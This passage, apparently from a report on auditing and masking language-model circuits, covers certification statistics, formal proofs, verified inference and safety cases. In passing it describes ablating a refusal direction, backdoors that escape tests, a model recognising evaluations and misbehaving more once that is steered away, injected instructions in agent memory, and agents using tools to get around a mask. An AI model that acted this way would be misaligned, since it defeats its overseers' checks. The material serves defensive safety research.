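He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were copying names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot test. They then recorded each claim and its predicted cost before the final audit.

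The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 live interventions per claim. Every certified set passed the threshold on a fresh sample of prompts. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of claims, although the ranges were designed to contain only 80%. An auditor could therefore quote a price for this kind of work in advance.

Finding the circuits took about 8 million interventions, including pilots, and certifying them took 340,000. A larger search adds little computation to certification, because the auditor needs evidence for only one successful set. The certification method averages the evidence over the candidates, giving more weight to those that the search proposed first. In the GPT-2 models, multiplying the evidence for all the candidates needed 5 to 143 times as many tests as averaging it.

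They also certified that removing one direction from the residual stream stops most refusals in five models, which took between 120 and 200 live tests. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on such a direction. The models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. An auditor could use the same statistics to check that a masked model still refuses harmful requests.

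### Why "nothing smaller works" costs more

Auditors can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but to show that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every individual head and every pair. He et al. needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out all the individual heads in a model, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all the pairs.

The models in which they tested pairs had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs of heads, so each pair took only about two interventions. That is usually enough to reject a pair, because most fail immediately, and a pair that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Larger sets take much more work because there are so many of them. A model with 56,280 pairs of heads has about 6.3 million sets of three, so ruling out every set of three would take roughly 100 times as much work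 as ruling out every pair.

Knowing that no smaller set of heads works helps an operator keep unnecessary parts off an allowlist, but the chosen heads may still have other functions. The tests on name copying in GPT-2 used 12 sentence templates and 149 names, and a head that passed them could also help with other tasks. To certify that a head does nothing else, auditors would need to test every other behaviour it might support, and nobody has a complete list of those behaviours.

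These sufficiency claims are also weaker than an allowlist requires. During each test, every other head and all the MLP layers still process the first prompt. A few heads can therefore change the model's answer even if they could not produce one alone. Auditors would need to repeat the tests with the mask in place and count how often the masked model gives an acceptable answer. The statistics would still apply, because they require only a sequence of successes and failures.

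Even then, a certificate would not rule out rare failures. By the same formula, an auditor would need at least 3 million tests without a single failure to establish that a masked model misbehaves on fewer than one request in a million. No number of tests would reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test prompts.

### Why an audit can expire

He and colleagues also studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a 160-million-parameter language model. The runs used the same method but different random starting weights and orderings of the training text. All ten models copied names with 91% to 99% accuracy, but they used different circuits. One head was enough in two models, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. The best single head succeeded 99.4% of the time in one model and 23.6% in another.

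Circuits also changed during a single training run. He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. In 106 of 161 comparisons, the smallest set of heads they found that passed a threshold of 80%, 90% or 95% changed in size. Some of these changes could reflect an imperfect search, but 33 are certain because one head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was enough at the other.

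In the run studied most closely, accuracy on name copying stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. An operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed that, over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29% and the smallest sufficient set grew from one head to five.

An unchanged benchmark score therefore doesn't justify keeping an old mask after an update. A small round of fine-tuning may disturb circuits much less than the thousands of training steps between checkpoints in this experiment, but the operator still has to check. Auditors could first repeat the old certification on the updated model, and search for a new circuit only if that fails. Some of the original explanation may remain useful. In 2024, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues reported in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that different heads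 could take over a task during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The mask would still need replacing in that case, because it lists particular heads.

Repeated audits vary widely in how much work they take. Across the Pythia checkpoints and tasks, the 1% of true claims that took the most work accounted for 54% of the total minimum work. If auditors allowed the same amount of work for every claim, they would have to at least quadruple that amount to halve the share of claims left unresolved. An operator with hundreds of circuits should expect a few of them to be too close to a threshold to certify.

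### Would other examples have given another circuit?

The circuit researchers find also depends on the examples they use to search for it. *Certified Circuits*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a way to identify the parts of a circuit that do not depend on a few particular examples. The method runs an existing search method many times, each time on a random subset of the data. It keeps the components that are selected consistently across runs and leaves the others undecided.

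A simplified calculation shows how this can give a guarantee. Suppose each random subset contains 10% of the examples, and the search selects a component in 95% of the subsets. Replacing one example can affect at most 10% of the subsets, so the search would still select the component in at least 85%. After four replacements, it would select the component in at least 55%, which is still a majority. Five replacements could lower the share to 45%, so the guarantee covers up to four.

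In two image models and GPT-2, the method produced circuits with up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than those found by existing methods. The computation it needs grows with the number of repetitions, because each one is a new search.

The guarantee covers only the choice of components, so the circuit may still explain the model incorrectly. If every example contains the same flaw, the search can make the same mistake in every subset. Leaving uncertain components undecided works better with an allowlist, which would cut them, than with a denylist.

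### Proving that a circuit agrees with the model

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody tested. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit's output stays within a stated distance of the full model's output for every input in a region. For an image model, the region could contain all of the infinitely many versions of a picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount.

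One method gives the same input to the full network and to a copy in which the parts outside the circuit have fixed values. A verifier program then searches a specified region of inputs for one that makes the two outputs differ by more than a set limit. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuit matches the full network to within that limit throughout the region. This is close to what an operator needs, because a mask also replaces the cut parts with fixed values.

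Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works with any values the parts outside it could take on inputs in the region. This tests whether those parts are irrelevant. An operator with one agreed set of substitute values for those parts could do without this stronger guarantee.

In experiments on image models, circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the full model after extremely small changes to the input, while circuits found with the verifier stayed within the limit throughout the region.

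They define four kinds of minimality. Consider a toy network with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It combines the outputs of six components with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component A outputs y, B and C each output x, D and E each output x XOR y, and F always outputs 0. The repeated terms cancel, so the network outputs y.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
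|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | A, B, C, D, E |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | A |

A circuit with components A, B and C can look minimal when auditors remove one component at a time, even though A can perform the task alone when B and C are removed together. Checking components one at a time could therefore leave pairs of unnecessary components on an allowlist.

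Stronger guarantees take more work. In a network with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search takes on the order of log n verifier calls. Making sure that every remaining component is necessary can take on the order of n² calls. For 1,000 components, that is about 10 calls compared with as many as a million, and each call may require a lot of computation.

In a language model, slightly changing the numbers that represent a word usually does not produce another word, so a region around one prompt may contain no other prompt a user could write. A valid proof over that region could therefore provide little evidence about differently worded requests.

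### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

For some text-like tasks, researchers can prove claims that hold for every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. A proof by brute force runs the model on every possible list. If each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists, and each extra number multiplies that total by 64.

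Understanding the model can shorten the proof. If an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, a researcher can prove a limit on how much the smaller numbers interfere, without checking every combination. This guarantees a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

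This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a vague or mistaken one will not support a short proof with a good guarantee. But the method has trouble with small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern. A short proof has to assume that the resulting errors add up in the worst possible way, so the guaranteed accuracy can be much lower than the real accuracy. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a main obstacle, and it would presumably be worse in a model with dozens of layers.

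### Combining approved circuits

A useful product would need many circuits at once. If auditors have approved 20 circuits separately, those circuits can be combined in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Testing each combination for one minute would take about two years.

An operator who uses one fixed mask runs only one of these combinations, the union of all 20, and auditors can test it directly. But different requests will activate different circuits within it, so a good overall score does not cover every interaction. If the software chooses circuits for each request, the operator also has to consider many masks.

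Circuits can interact even when each is harmless alone. Suppose circuits A and B each send a signal of 0.6 to component R, which outputs

R = max(0, a + b − 1)

Here a and b are the signals from A and B. R outputs 0 when only one circuit is active and 0.2 when both are. Auditors who tested A with B cut, then B with A cut, would never see R respond.

In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), Mondorf, Wold and Plank located circuits for ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, in one transformer. Circuits for similar operations shared many components and could partly do each other's tasks. The researchers could also combine circuits, for example by taking their union, to represent more complex abilities of the model.

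This is encouraging for an operator who wants a masked model to do more than a list of isolated tasks. It also means that approving two circuits is not enough to approve everything their union can do. This study used strings from an artificial grammar, so it gives little idea of how often combining harmless circuits would produce dangerous abilities in a large model.

Reliability can also fall. If a request needs five circuits that each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all five work only 77% of the time. Auditors could test all 190 pairs among 20 circuits and then test the full mask on realistic requests. They would catch many common problems this way, but could still miss an interaction between three or more circuits on an unusual request.

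### Can anyone audit a whole model?

Auditors only have to examine the parts on the allowlist, but for a general-purpose assistant that could be most of the model. Researchers disagree about whether they will ever understand that much of a model.

The most optimistic recent argument is Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, one example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both.

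The essay also covers a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons whose jobs seem unrelated turn out to have started with one idea and expanded to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

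If this is right, auditors could examine a model's own neurons instead of a second network trained to describe them, and would not have to decide how to handle the error terms that sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave behind. But an auditor also needs to know what a neuron does besides its main job. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% would be at least 65,000 poles. An operator could try leaving those off the allowlist, but the model would perform somewhat worse.

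Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Critics quoted in *Media Monitor* are more sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

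inneratom-ai raises a more specific doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in experts respond to a narrow range of tokens partly because the router sends each expert a narrow range. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model Goodfire used in its technical study, and plans a separate test of the 90% estimate. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished architectures.

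Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned away from trying to understand whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, although they do not rule it out or want others to stop trying. They now choose problems where partial understanding is useful and where they can measure success. For example, they had expected classifiers built on interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

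Their main example of useful partial understanding is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it was good at recognising them as tests. When researchers used activation steering to weaken this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know the model's pathways to discover that the original result was misleading.

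*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post about a podcast, quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". An allowlist would require guarantees of this kind. Some readers of DeepMind's post objected to settling for less. One argued that much of the field no longer aims to solve the problem of misaligned AI, while others replied that partial methods can still greatly reduce the risk.

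Anthropic has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. By December 2026, the team was giving more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading its text may reveal less about what it is doing.

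The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal signals while it runs, and investigating why models misbehave. A monitor that detects one kind of problem can be useful even when most of the model remains unexplained, but an allowlist requires an explanation for every part it keeps. An operator who wants an allowlist would have to rely on research that these two companies no longer treat as their main goal.

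## What would the restriction guarantee?

An operator who runs a deployed model under an approved mask might want to make four claims about it. Each claim needs different evidence, and even a complete audit would support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The approved masked model is the one that ran | Control of the serving software, or evidence that an outsider can check |
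| The cut parts had no influence on the output | A correctly applied mask |
| The kept parts are enough for the intended tasks | Tests of each task with the mask in place |
| The kept parts never produce a certain harm | A proof or argument that covers every input the model could receive |

A correctly applied mask is enough to establish the structural guarantee that the cut parts of the model do not affect its output, but it cannot by itself establish the behavioural guarantee that the model will not cause harm.

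### What follows from the mask

Suppose the software gives every cut component a fixed output. The earliest kept components can then read only the input and those fixed values. Each later one can read only the input, the fixed values and whatever earlier kept components wrote. The masked model therefore computes

output = f(x, kept weights, c)

where x is the input and c is the list of fixed values. The weights of the cut components do not appear, so they cannot affect the output for any input, including one that an attacker designs. The operator can check the software by filling the cut weights with random numbers, which should leave every output unchanged.

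The fixed values still affect the output. Suppose a model refuses a request when s + r is greater than 1. A kept component supplies s, which is 0.5 for both a harmless request and a harmful one. A cut component used to supply r, which was 0 for the harmless request and 1 for the harmful one, so the full model refused only the harmful one. If the mask fixes r at 0.1, the model answers both requests, and if it fixes r at 0.8, the model refuses both. The fixed value determines the response even though it carries no information about which request is harmful. A fixed vector added at one layer works just like activation steering, so a badly chosen one could push the model towards an unwanted trait on every request.

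The guarantee also fails if information from the cut parts reaches the answer another way. If the software runs the whole model first and uses the result to choose a mask, the choice of mask carries information from the cut parts into the answer. Reusing stored results from an unmasked run would have the same effect.

A mask limits which parts of the model run but not what they compute, so it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Suppose auditors approve a circuit that copies a name from the prompt to the output. If a user puts an insult where the name would normally go, the circuit may copy the insult. The model would then insult someone even though the cut parts stayed off and the circuit did what the auditors approved.

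### Checking which model ran

An operator can inspect its own serving software, but a customer or regulator sees only the text the model returns. Several systems published in 2026 are designed mainly to help outsiders catch a provider that secretly substitutes a different model. They could also check that the provider is using the mask if auditors treated the masked version as a separate model and published a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered a weight, a fixed value or the mask.

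One approach uses trusted hardware, which isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a record of the software it loaded. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips and notes that only certain Nvidia hardware supports the approach. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched in 2025, where a server releases keys only to a machine whose startup software matches approved measurements. An auditor could use such a server to withhold the model from machines without the masking software. But according to noze, Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and an operator who wanted to cheat might have the chips in its own building.

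Guo and colleagues' system checks a random sample of answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers. The provider must recompute each answer with a full-precision version of the promised model and prove how far its original next-token predictions differed from the recomputed ones. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently. For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded a set threshold on 0.017% of tokens when the provider was honest and on 11% when it had substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

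Recording the data for these checks reduced the models' throughput by at most 1%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but an auditor needs few of them. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check of a dishonest answer has a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider.

These assumptions fit a provider that cheats to save money. Guo and colleagues exclude substitutions that cost the provider more to run, and switching off a mask may be one of them. An operator might also switch off the mask for only a few customers. If it did so on one request in 1,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 checks. The prototype also computed its proofs inside trusted hardware, so it still depends on the chip maker.

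Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe AFTUNE, which checks pieces of the computation. The provider divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers, saves the signals that pass between them, and sends the client a fingerprint of each signal. The client later picks some blocks for trusted hardware to recompute. If the provider has tampered with k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of them all,

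chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

A client who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks has a 65% chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100 of the 1,000, but only a 1% chance if the provider tampered with one. To run a component that the restriction removed, the provider could tamper with only the block that contains it.

Rounding leaves another gap because the client has to tolerate small mismatches between the original and recomputed signals. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, these mismatches were large enough for an attacker to exploit. Using 32-bit numbers made them 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. The record-keeping made fine-tuning two language models take 11% to 36% longer.

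*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) added about 1% to the provider's running time for LLaMA 2. However, the client checks only selected layers, so it could miss a component that should have been cut but still runs in another layer.

A cryptographic proof can cover the whole computation without trusted hardware. The provider attaches a proof to each answer showing that the model with the published fingerprint produced it, and a client can check the proof without having the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one such system, and *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced another, called FlashProve. The table gives figures for Sable from Solberg's paper and figures for FlashProve from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

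| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Cost of a proof, relative to running the model | 41–50 times | 72–94 times |
| Size of a proof | 106–477 MiB | about 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 19–56 seconds | about 17 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

The relative overheads use different baselines, so they do not show which system is faster. The proofs also cover different amounts of the answer. Sable proves every token, including the random choices, which depend on a number the client supplies. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves only one token by default but offers a looser check for a whole reply.

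Sable's exactness comes from replacing the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which changes the model slightly. In one test, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's only 86.3% of the time. Auditors would therefore have to examine the whole-number version. A client could also work out all of the model's weights from about 19,000 of Sable's proofs, so the system is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Solberg also warns that the fingerprint for the model's fixed constants must never come from the provider, because the provider could then choose the constants. The same rule should apply to the fixed values in a mask.

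FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the working code all match. In *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) lists a similar use, in which regulators check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove answers from ordinary serving software without changing its arithmetic. This took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

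An exact proof is the best fit for a mask because it allows no margin of error that could conceal a small signal from a cut part. At these prices, most operators could probably afford exact proofs only for a sample of answers or for the most sensitive ones.

### Control-flow integrity

Software security has a similar guarantee. Many attacks on programs exploit a memory error to change which instructions the program runs next. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) defends against this by rewriting programs so they can jump only to approved destinations. *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (2005), by the same group, sets out the exact assumptions and guarantees. As with a mask, the defence doesn't require anyone to predict the attack.

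Control-flow integrity, which restricts a program to an approved list of jumps, still leaves room for misuse. Suppose a program checks whether a user is an administrator, then jumps to either a settings page or an error message. Both jumps are on the approved list, so an attacker who can change the stored answer from "no" to "yes" will reach the settings page without making a forbidden jump. Programmers therefore need other protections. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) combines control-flow integrity with a method that stops attackers from changing a function's local variables.

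The comparison with neural networks fails, in part because a program's approved jumps come from its source code, where a programmer wrote down what the program should do. A network has no such source code, so auditors have to infer from experiments which connections it needs.

A program changes its behavior largely by taking different jumps in its code. A dense network uses all its approved connections on every input, and its behavior changes with the signals they carry. Anyone who writes a prompt changes those signals, so an attacker doesn't need to break the mask. Misuse within approved paths is therefore a much bigger problem for a masked network than for a program.

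### What a million clean tests show

Testing can provide some evidence about behaviour. If a masked model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes N independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After one million tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per million requests. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that allows up to about 300 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

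The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests that users will send. A million prompts generated from a dozen templates would violate this assumption. Adversarial users also violate it, because they search for inputs that make the model fail. If only one prompt in a trillion causes a failure, ordinary users may never send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and publish it. The structural guarantee holds for every input, so it also covers the ones attackers find.

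### Could anyone prove that a model is safe?

Some researchers think it is impossible in practice to prove that a language model will never produce harmful output. One reason is that Qwen2.5-32B, for example, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹⁸ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof would have to cover enormous sets of prompts at once, which researchers have managed only for much smaller networks.

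Defining harm may be even harder. A proof needs an exact rule for which outputs are harmful, but the same piece of code could help a security tester or a thief. A rule strict enough to exclude every harmful use would also exclude a lot of legitimate work.

These are strong objections to a general proof of safety, but they need not apply to narrower claims. The structural guarantee covers all 10⁵¹⁸ prompts because it concerns connections, not the meaning of the output. An operator can also prove some claims about behaviour by restricting the output. If the software lets a model that reviews invoices answer only "approve" or "refer", the model cannot write instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt, though it can still approve a fraudulent invoice.

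Narrow claims can be useful in a safety case, a document that safety-critical industries use to justify running a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. An operator would therefore have to show, for example, that the model is safe enough to review invoices at a particular company, which is much easier than showing that it is safe for every use. The safety case has to stay current while the system is in use, so retraining the model would require new evidence.

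*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that depend on controls, such as a disabled network connection, from claims that depend on a model being unable or unwilling to do something. An auditor can confirm a claim about a control, such as "these components cannot affect the output", by inspecting the mask and the software. The mask is only part of the evidence for a claim about inability, such as "this model cannot help someone make a weapon". The operator would also need people to attack the masked model to try to get that help.

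### How much the guarantee helps against each threat

When the threat is misuse of a known capability, testers can measure how well the masked model performs the hazardous task. The operator can then combine this evidence about behaviour with evidence about the model's structure. The main remaining risk is that the approved parts alone can do enough of the task to cause harm.

The guarantee adds most when the threat is hidden behaviour, because tests are bad at detecting it. However, an operator who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot tell whether the mask has disabled it or whether it runs entirely through approved parts, because the evidence in the safety case could be the same either way.

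The guarantee helps least with unplanned mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, because approved parts can make them too. The audit is more useful than the mask here because it can show which inputs a circuit handles badly, so the operator can keep those inputs away from the model.

### Tools and memory

An agent is a model that works through a task in repeated steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A mask on the model does not restrict those tools. If the mask cuts the parts of the model needed for a calculation, the agent may be able to write a program to do the calculation. With internet access, the agent could send the question to another company's unmasked model and copy the answer. In both cases, the structural guarantee would still hold for every forward pass of the masked model.

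An agent's memory can also bring in material from outside the mask. Many agents save notes and read them in later sessions. A note might contain the result of a web search, instructions an attacker hid on a web page, or text the model wrote before the operator introduced the mask. The approved parts would process the note like any other input. A cryptographic proof would show that the model processed it correctly, but not that it came from a trustworthy source.

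The operator therefore needs separate controls on tools and memory. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a system that can run only approved tools in an isolated environment. An allowlist of tools is much easier to write than an allowlist of neurons, because people design each tool for a purpose and software can log every use. But approved tools that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read customer files and send emails could leak the files.

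The operator could record where each note in the agent's memory came from and which mask was active when the model wrote it. The software could then block notes from unapproved sources. It would also have to track notes that the agent bases on other notes, since a summary of a malicious web page can contain the same instructions as the page.
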